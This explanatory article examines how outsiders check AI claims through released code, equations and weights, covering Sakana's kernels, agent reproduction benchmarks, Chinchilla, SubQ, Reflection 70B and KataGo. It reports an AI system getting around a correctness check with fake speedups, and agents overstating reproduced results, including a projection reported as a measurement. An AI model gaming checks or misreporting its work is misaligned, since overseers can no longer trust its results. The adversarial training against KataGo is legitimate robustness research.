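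Within days, Sakana admitted that its system had found a way around the correctness check, apologized and promised to revise its paper. Chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to a headline carried by Techmeme. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reported an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 benchmark tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49 times, or 49% faster, which is within Ha's range. The team had found kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

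Some of those flaws had nothing to do with memory. For example, one type of task was to compute the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. The average is the same for every input of a given size, so a kernel can return that constant without reading the input. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions.

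A reader can catch some impossible speedups without running anything. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format used, so the job needs at least

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds.

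If a developer reports a time below the limit, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work. Times above the limit can also come from cheating, so passing this check proves little.

The web page of the original announcement now carries the revised paper's title and abstract, so a reader who follows an old link won't see what Sakana first claimed. The released kernels remained useful, though. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took Sakana's fastest correct kernel, and if a review found cheating, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. They could do this because Sakana had published its slower kernels as well as its fastest ones.

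### How much released code helps

FastRender and the AI CUDA Engineer attracted unusual attention. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) gives a more typical picture. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

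| What was public | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and 33% of those without. If code made no difference, a gap this large in its favor would occur about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but the sample is tiny and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful, which would make the code look more helpful than it is.

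"Fully reproduced" is also a generous label, because it covers only the experiments the team finished. For one paper with code, the team finished 1 of 10 experiments. It finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, none of which came with code.

Surprisingly, poor documentation, missing pieces of code and uncertainty about the version did not predict whether Gundersen and colleagues would fail to reproduce a paper, but problems with the data did. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described. It also failed to reproduce the two papers released with only compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read, and it classed these with the papers that had no code.

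### Agents that reproduce papers

Checking one paper can take an expert forty hours, which is partly why few people do it. AI agents have greatly reduced the work involved. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The best agents initially scored around 20%. In December 2025, the benchmark's creators announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%.

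The same model had scored 42% with the creators' own harness. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code raised that to 78%, and the rest of the increase came from correcting grading errors and removing a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The creators had chosen papers whose code they could already run and had left out anything that took 45 minutes or longer, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that an agent can reproduce 95% of papers with public code.

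PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. The best agent averaged 21.0% at launch. *RECLAIM*, from September 2026, covers both situations with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The best result was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when the code was missing. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most didn't fail for lack of computing power.

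The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these figures understate what agents can now do. In November 2026, *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 1,029 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers with public code. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2% of the results and Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced 67.6%. Running Opus 5 once on all 36 papers cost about $3,480, or less than $100 per paper, not counting the graphics chips.

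Wang and colleagues then had an agent repair each repository and add installation steps, a launcher for each experiment and a guide explaining its choices. After these changes, all four models averaged above 90%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 23.2 points and Opus 5 only 5.5, which suggests that stronger models had been filling in details missing from the original repositories.

The 1,029 results were also ones that people had already reproduced. Wang and colleagues started with 1,463, and five people, who could use coding agents, tried to reproduce each one. For 183 results, or about one in eight, the code ran but the number didn't match the paper's. Another 186 could not be reproduced because of missing files, dependency problems or faulty code, and 65 needed too much computing power or access that was restricted. Even for recent, well-reviewed papers with public code, people failed to reproduce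 about 30% of the results, though some of those may still be correct.

Agents' reports of their own results also need checking. In *RECLAIM*, agents reported reproducing 128 results, but an AI auditor that read the logs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and had 10. In *ReproBridge*, Gemini 3.8 Flash used the original code and submitted 869 numbers close enough to the published ones, but the auditor rejected 173 of them because of how the agent had obtained them. In one case the auditor caught, an agent had measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for the full dataset. The auditor also missed some invalid results, catching 31 of 39 in a sample that two people reviewed by hand. Anyone who has an agent check a paper should therefore keep the logs as well as the verdict.

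Outside machine learning, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 biomedical papers in *ClaroAI-Bench*. Scores were 2.9 times higher for papers with accessible data and code than for restricted ones.

### Published code and the code in use

A repository that builds and runs may still not contain what the developer used. Wang and colleagues found a paper on shrinking neural networks whose released code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The model's error measure was 8.898 with that code and 2.288 once this was fixed, close to the 2.303 reported in the paper. The authors must have used different code or arranged their image files differently. In another case, a setting that controls how fast a model learns was ten times higher in the code than in the paper.

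These are probably honest slips, and the published numbers gave them away. It is harder to catch a mismatch in a service that runs on a company's own computers. Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The code predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) + …

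The weights were dated April 2023, and Twitter said it adjusted them from time to time, so it could change what people saw without changing the published formula. It also withheld the trained models, the training data and the code for choosing ads. Its reasons for leaving things out included protecting users' privacy and keeping spammers from learning how to get around its defenses. But without those parts, nobody outside Twitter could run the system and compare its ranking with a real feed.

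Readers found a label in Twitter's public ranking code that marked posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers said the label was only used to gather statistics, and removed it from the public code. Outsiders could confirm the removal, but not whether the live system treated Musk's posts differently. In January 2026, X published the code of a successor that ranks posts with a model based on Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The ranking now depends more on what that model has learned and less on rules that people can read.

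xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a user's question, in May 2025. Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Many people pointed to a line in the published prompt that told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted the line. A few days later, xAI gave a different explanation. An update to other code had added a set of old instructions to what Grok received, and they had stayed active for 16 hours.

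If that account is right, the published prompt contained only part of Grok's instructions. Asking a chatbot to recite its instructions is a weak check, since it may refuse or make some up. Outsiders can sometimes check a downloadable program by building the published source and comparing the result, byte for byte, with the developer's version. They have no copy of X's feed or Grok to compare, because both run on the companies' own servers.

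## Published equations and method descriptions

A company that keeps its code private may still describe its method in words, equations or pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps, written for people to read). Outsiders can't run a description, but they can work out what follows from it and build their own version of the method.

One equation can settle a lot. Most language models relate the parts of a text to one another through an operation called attention. The model turns each token into three lists of d numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, the output is

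o_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d).

The product q_i · k_j scores how relevant token j is to token i, and the weights w_ij for each i add up to 1. This definition is exact enough that two people could program it separately and get the same numbers. Because the output is a weighted average of the value vectors, no number in it can exceed the largest number in the same position among those vectors, however the developer trained the model. The definition also requires a comparison for each of the n² pairs in a text of n tokens, so doubling the text's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

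But the equation can't show that a trained model will give high weights to the right tokens, because that depends on the learned numbers used to compute q and k. It also can't show that the developer's program implements the equation correctly. Wang and colleagues found papers whose released code did not match the text.

### Implementing papers from their text

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported trying to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, from their descriptions alone, without looking at the authors' code. An attempt counted as a success if Raff's own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

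Raff also recorded features of each paper and checked which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproduced. Dense mathematics may be harder to turn into a program, or it may appear more often in papers about difficult methods, and Raff's data can't separate these explanations. Papers that Raff found readable were more likely to be reproduced, as were those that listed their hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training.

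Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers, and reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of the others. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, but a gap that large suggests that many papers left out something an implementer needed.

These results come only from Raff, who chose papers out of interest over many years, so 63.5% isn't an estimate for the whole field. Some of the failures may also have been Raff's own mistakes. The methods were small enough for one researcher to run, unlike training a large language model today.

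### Equations that impress readers

Equations can also make work look better than it is. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two real research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context, but on average readers rated an abstract more highly when it included the sentence.

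The effect depended on the readers' academic training. Among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, 62% gave the higher rating to the abstract with the equation. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, which is about what chance would produce. An engineer reading an AI company's technical post is therefore probably less easily swayed by an equation than an investor or a journalist, though Eriksson didn't test AI papers.

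Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that experts also present one another with mathematics that impresses or confuses instead of clarifying the argument. They called this "mathiness," a word they borrowed from the economist Paul Romer. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did little to support the paper's main use of Adam. The proof also turned out to be wrong.

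The original Adam paper stated both the algorithm and its convergence theorem exactly. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) needed that precision to build a simple convex problem on which Adam fails. Even so, people kept using Adam because it worked in their experiments.

### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how large a language model should be for a given training budget. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

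L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. A sets the size of the penalty for a small model, and α sets how fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for limited data. The published estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

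Anyone can turn these numbers into advice. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and finding the lowest loss gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute, C, was about 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations. For that much compute, the published estimates give an optimum of about 32 billion weights and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per weight. Rounding in the exponents accounts for part of the difference from Chinchilla's actual size, since Hoffmann and colleagues got about 40 billion weights from the same method. They built Chinchilla with 20 tokens per weight, in line with two other methods in the same paper.

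In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement. DeepMind hadn't released the data from its training runs, but one figure showed each run as a dot whose position gave the model's size and training budget and whose color gave the loss. The figure was stored as shapes with exact coordinates, so the researchers could read off the positions and match the colors against the color scale. They recovered about 240 runs and fitted the same formula again.

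| | E | A | B | α | β | Best size for Chinchilla's budget | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 73 billion | 18 |

The new estimates fitted the recovered data much better and agreed with the results of the paper's other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the published error margins implausibly narrow. DeepMind had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on C. An estimate that precise would have taken more than 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Members of the original team later said their fitting program had stopped too early.

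The correction took no new training runs. Reading losses from colors is imprecise, and some runs were missing, but neither problem is big enough to explain the difference. The refit gives a better summary of DeepMind's experiments, though it can't show that the formula holds for much larger models or different training data.

### AlphaFold 3's pseudocode

In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules they bind to. The paper included detailed pseudocode but not the system's code. Researchers could use the system on a website, which capped the number of predictions per day and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so they couldn't try it on new drug candidates.

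More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published the AlphaFold 3 paper with pseudocode instead of code. They argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the journal had not applied its own policy on sharing code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that companies do a great deal of important research and might not publish it at all under stricter rules. Isomorphic planned to use AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. The editors also mentioned the risk that someone might misuse such a tool to design biological threats.

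Within days of publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper, DeepMind promised to release the code, and it did so that November for noncommercial use. Academics could apply for the model weights. By then other teams had built their own versions from the published description, including Baidu's HelixFold3 and Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery. On a standard test of fitting small molecules to proteins, Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

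The pseudocode was therefore good enough for well-funded specialists, though not flawless. Ligo Biosciences, which published a partial version, listed what it believed were mistakes, including a step whose final result the rest of the program never used. The other teams trained their own weights and changed parts of the design. Their results are good evidence that the method can reach the accuracy DeepMind reported, but checking DeepMind's own scores still required DeepMind's weights.

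### SubQ and the missing selection rule

Outsiders had much less to build from with SubQ, a language model that the Miami start-up Subquadratic announced on May 5, 2026. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), the company's chief executive, described it as the first large language model on a "fully subquadratic architecture", in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. Dangel also reported a "research result" with an input of 12 million tokens, at which SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less computation for attention than other leading models. The company offered early testers a version called SubQ 1M-Preview.

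Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), a technical post from the launch, describes Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) in words. For each token, the model selects positions based on their content and computes attention only over those. The post gives no equation or algorithm for the selection. According to VentureBeat's *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* (2026), the full technical report was still "coming soon".

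Dangel wrote in the launch post that SSA takes "63% less compute" than standard attention, but the technical post gives the figure as 62.8 times less at 1 million tokens. A 63% cut is only a 2.7-fold reduction, so the figure in the launch post is probably a mistake.

#### What a thousand-fold saving requires

Standard attention compares n² pairs of tokens. If each token attends to only m others, the number of pairs falls to n × m, and the saving is

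n² ÷ (n × m) = n/m.

For a saving of 1,000 at n = 12,000,000, m has to be 12,000. Each token then attends to one-thousandth of the input. (Language models usually let a token look only at earlier ones, which roughly halves the average number of tokens attended to but leaves the fraction the same.)

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), a June post about the next version, says each token attends to 0.13% of the others. At 12 million tokens, that is about 15,600 tokens each and roughly a 770-fold saving, so the post's "nearly 1,000x" is generous. Measurements by Appen, which Subquadratic hired to test the model, are consistent with this. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, found 7.9 times fewer operations at 128,000 tokens and 62.8 times fewer at 1 million. Both figures imply that each token attends to about 16,700 others.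 If that number stays fixed, the saving at 12 million tokens is about 720-fold.

The same arithmetic can help check a claim about price. Subquadratic told a reporter that running RULER, a standard long-text test, cost $8 with SubQ and about $2,600 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, a 325-fold difference. But the test used inputs of 128,000 tokens, and at that length the attention saving is about eightfold. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as a smaller model or Anthropic's prices.

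#### Picking the right tokens, and paying for it

The ratio n/m doesn't depend on which tokens the model selects. A sliding window, in which each token attends only to the latest 12,000 tokens, would save exactly as much computation, but no token could attend directly to anything earlier. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Gervais (2026) compared this method with linear attention fitted to existing models after training. The sliding window, with a few fixed positions added, scored 2 to 10 times higher on tests of finding and using facts in long texts. Both methods avoid computation that grows quadratically with text length, so low computation alone is little evidence of quality.

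The ratio also leaves out the work of choosing. An obvious way to find the best 12,000 tokens is to score all 12 million for every token, but that means n² scores again. Suppose each score costs a fraction c of a full comparison. The total saving is then

1 ÷ (c + m/n).

With c = 0.01 and m/n = 0.001, the saving falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 91. Subquadratic criticizes a competing method from the Chinese company DeepSeek on these grounds. That method's selector uses little compute per pair but scores every pair.

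A selector can choose tokens without scoring every pair. In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Millidge (2026) groups tokens into a tree of summaries and searches it from the top down. A tree with 15 branches at each of six levels covers about 11 million tokens, and following one path takes only 90 comparisons. The model has to follow many paths, and the tree gets deeper as the text grows, so the total computation still grows somewhat faster than the length of the text. Subquadratic claims strictly linear growth, so its selector can do only a fixed amount of work per token, however long the text is. Without the selection rule, readers can't judge how it does this.

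#### What Appen measured

Appen's timings are the best evidence that SSA needs little compute. At 1 million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds, and FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of standard attention, took 21.4 seconds. When the input became eight times longer, SSA took 7.95 times as long. If the timed run included the selection, quadratic computation can account for little of SSA's time up to 1 million tokens. The timings go no further, so the compute saving at 12 million tokens is an extrapolation.

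Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh got mixed results on whether SubQ picks the right tokens. In RULER tests at 128,000 tokens, the model found a single hidden fact every time, but accuracy fell to 96% with two keys (the labels that identify each fact), 83% with four and 68% with eight. The June version averaged 99.12% over all 13 RULER tasks, so it scored at least 88% on every one. But the 16,700 tokens the model picks are about 13% of a 128,000-token text, and at 12 million tokens it picks only about 0.13%.

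The evidence at 12 million tokens is thin. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) used one of RULER's easiest tasks, finding a single fact, with 50 samples at each length. At 12 million tokens the model got 49 of 50 right (98%), which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The paper also reports that the 6- and 12-million-token results came from a "nano" variant, though Subquadratic's June post lists them under SubQ 1.1 Small.

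Subquadratic published the model card on June 16, six weeks after the launch. In the accompanying post, it said it had taken an open-weight model, replaced the attention mechanism and trained the result on roughly a trillion more tokens. The post doesn't name the original model. Alex Whedon, a co-founder, had already confirmed in May that SubQ used open-source weights, after the AI engineer Will Depue guessed that it was based on Kimi or DeepSeek. Starting from someone else's weights is common, but it makes SubQ's scores on short questions weak evidence for SSA, since much of that ability may have come from the original model.

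Depue was still unconvinced in June. In The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, he conceded that Subquadratic may have built "something real and useful", but said the public evidence did not yet justify the company's claim to have solved the quadratic problem.

#### The public release

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic opened public access to Savant, a new model with an input limit of 4 million tokens. The company had been aiming for 50 million by the end of the year, according to VentureBeat, or 100 million, according to eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*. In Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026), Whedon, now chief executive, says the limit is meant to let customers get used to such long inputs first.

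Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 575-fold saving at 4 million tokens, in a count that includes the selection. The company also reports 92.6% on all 13 RULER tasks at that length, which is much better evidence of good selection than finding one fact. It still gives no formula for the selection in its account of how Savant works, and it calls SSA "a proprietary algorithm" on its product page.

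Subquadratic now says that Savant uses the same amount of computation per token at any input length, but this doesn't fit the company's own chart. If the amount is constant, the saving over standard attention should rise linearly with input length. On the chart, the saving rises from 23 to 72 between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, then only to 114 at 1 million, a smaller rise over a longer stretch. The number of selected tokens may change with length, but the company hasn't published enough to tell.

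Outsiders can now test some of this. At $0.10 per million input tokens, a question with a 4-million-token text costs about $0.40, so a hundred cost about $40. Subquadratic reports a wait of 10.28 seconds before the first word of an answer at 1 million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million. The wait is about 4.4 times longer, but it would be 16 times longer if computing time were purely quadratic in input length. A customer can repeat the timing, although Subquadratic could be using more chips for longer inputs. Nobody can use the public model to check the 12-million-token result.

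## Downloadable model weights

Customers can use Subquadratic's Savant only through the company's servers. Other developers let anyone download a model's weights, usually from Hugging Face. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary graphics card, but a university lab can rent enough chips to run it.

A downloaded copy of a model's weights doesn't change, so someone can rerun a test years later on the same checkpoint that an earlier tester used. The developer may still have announced scores from a different checkpoint, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025, but outsiders can find that out by running the tests.

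People can also test their own copy in ways that few hosted demos allow. They can remove or replace part of the model and measure how far the score falls (an ablation). They can train it further, or run millions of queries to look for failures without the developer charging them or cutting them off. They can also try to identify the model it was trained from. When a developer trains an existing model a little further, most weights barely change, so subtracting the original weights from the new ones leaves numbers close to zero. Without SubQ's weights, people could only guess at its base model.

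Public weights also give testers something to compare a hosted service with. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from a service with a sample from a reference copy of the model, and tests statistically whether both could have come from the same model. Of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. Some providers may have compressed the model to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial resellers of closed models. One reseller's GPT-5 failed it on mathematics and science questions. But with closed models, the reference answers have to come from the official service, which the developer can change.

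### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". He said he had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to draft an answer, check it for mistakes and correct them. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), he claimed that the model could compete with the best closed models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

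Anyone could download the weights, and within days Artificial Analysis found that Reflection scored below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that the upload had mixed up weights from several models and that his company's own version worked better. He gave a few testers private access to a hosted version. Artificial Analysis got better scores from it but couldn't confirm which model was answering. Shumer's team then uploaded new weights, which also scored much lower than the private version.

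Users found signs that the hosted version sometimes passed their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including answers that referred to Claude by name. People who examined the downloadable weights concluded that these came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

Shumer apologized on September 10. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, admitted the same day that he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. Shumer had invested in Glaive but did not disclose this at the launch.

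Nearly a month after the release, Chaudhary published a longer explanation, which VentureBeat (2024) covered in a second article. He had found a bug in the testing code that mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | Claimed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
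| HumanEval | Programming | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

This time Chaudhary released the weights, training data, training scripts and testing code, so anyone could try to reproduce the corrected scores. He denied that the hosted version had ever used Claude, though he could reproduce some of the odd behavior that had made people suspicious.

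The bug plausibly explains the inflated mathematics scores, but not why the private version beat the downloadable weights when Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on both. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that would sometimes call itself Claude. Weights published in October can't show what a server was running in September, so both the accusation and the denial remain unproven.

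### Beating KataGo

Rerunning standard tests was enough to expose the problem with Reflection, but the worst weakness in KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, was harder to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it before anyone found the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

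The attacking program started with random moves and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It planned ahead by using KataGo's own neural network to predict its opponent's replies. It would have lost every early game against the full-strength version, so the researchers first trained it against older, weaker checkpoints that KataGo's developers had kept public. They moved it to stronger checkpoints as it began to win.

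The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with an extra rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played. The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, often while KataGo still estimated its chance of winning at above 99%.

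The second attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

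The attacker loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. Other players used the strategy to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose weights are not public. A weakness that researchers find in an open model can therefore also exist in a closed one.

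KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions, and the old attacker won none of 50 games against one of the new networks. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when that network used more search. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones.

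KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary games, but calling it superhuman no longer implies that a person can't beat it. Wang and colleagues needed a copy they could run as often as they liked, though they never looked at the weights directly. A hosted version would have worked only if its owner had allowed a huge number of games and shown them the network's raw output.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

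Outsiders can also use a developer's released materials to check why a model does well. In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. It attributed the score to HRM's brain-inspired design, in which a slow "planner" and a fast "worker" take turns.

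ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 puzzles it keeps offline. The model solved 32% of them, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. With so few puzzles, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 42%, so the result is compatible with Sapient's figure. The foundation called the result impressive for such a small model.

The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's, without any tuning. The step in which HRM feeds its answer back into itself and revises it mattered much more, though Sapient's paper had said little about it. A single revision raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and eight passes doubled it.

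They also retrained HRM only on the example grids from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, without the 560 other puzzles Sapient had used. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from training on those particular puzzles. It can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. The model never saw the solutions to the test grids, so Sapient hadn't leaked the answers.

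The foundation's analysis roughly confirmed Sapient's score but did not support most of Sapient's explanation for it. Later work supports that analysis. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Sapient's model, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single network of 7 million weights and scores 45%.

The HRM analysis needed Sapient's code as well as a trained model, because the researchers had to retrain each altered version. They could afford this only because HRM is so small that one full run of training and testing cost $148.50. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested HRM's successor using the released checkpoint. When they replaced the label that identifies the puzzle, the model solved none of the puzzles.

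### Rechecking reinforcement learning

In 2025 many small teams reported that they had made open-weight models better at mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the responses that earn a reward more likely. Many tested their models on questions from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. One year's AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

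Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Models pick their words partly at random, so scores for the same checkpoint varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running a model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even when the score was averaged over several runs.

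They then tested the teams' released checkpoints ten times each on AIME under the same conditions. The Open-RS models had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks over the small DeepSeek model they started from. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 questions, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, did improve, from 28.7% to 37.0% on the 2024 questions and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 ones. Two more gained on the 2024 questions but little on the 2025 ones, which suggests their teams had tuned them to the older test.

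Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a different fault in seven widely shared papers. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model well below what others had measured. One paper reported that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper gave the untrained model's score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that starting point, the gain is about 6 points. Training may mainly have taught the model to give its answers in the format the test expected.

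That subtraction compares scores from two different test procedures. A better procedure might raise the trained model's score just as much, in which case the original gain would be real. Checking this requires testing both models with the same procedure, but as far as Chandak and colleagues knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked researchers to publish checkpoints and the model's individual answers with future papers.

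The same Qwen model also seems to have been trained on the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It completed none of the questions in a newer set. When the researchers trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems instead, correct rewards improved its performance, but random rewards did not reliably help.

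Contamination may not fully explain such surprising results. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links them more generally to how well a model already suits the task. Still, anyone studying the effect of random rewards should start with a test that was not in the model's training data.

### DeepSeek-R1

Much of this work followed the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. The paper's central claim was that a model could learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and no worked examples to copy. DeepSeek called the version trained this way R1-Zero.

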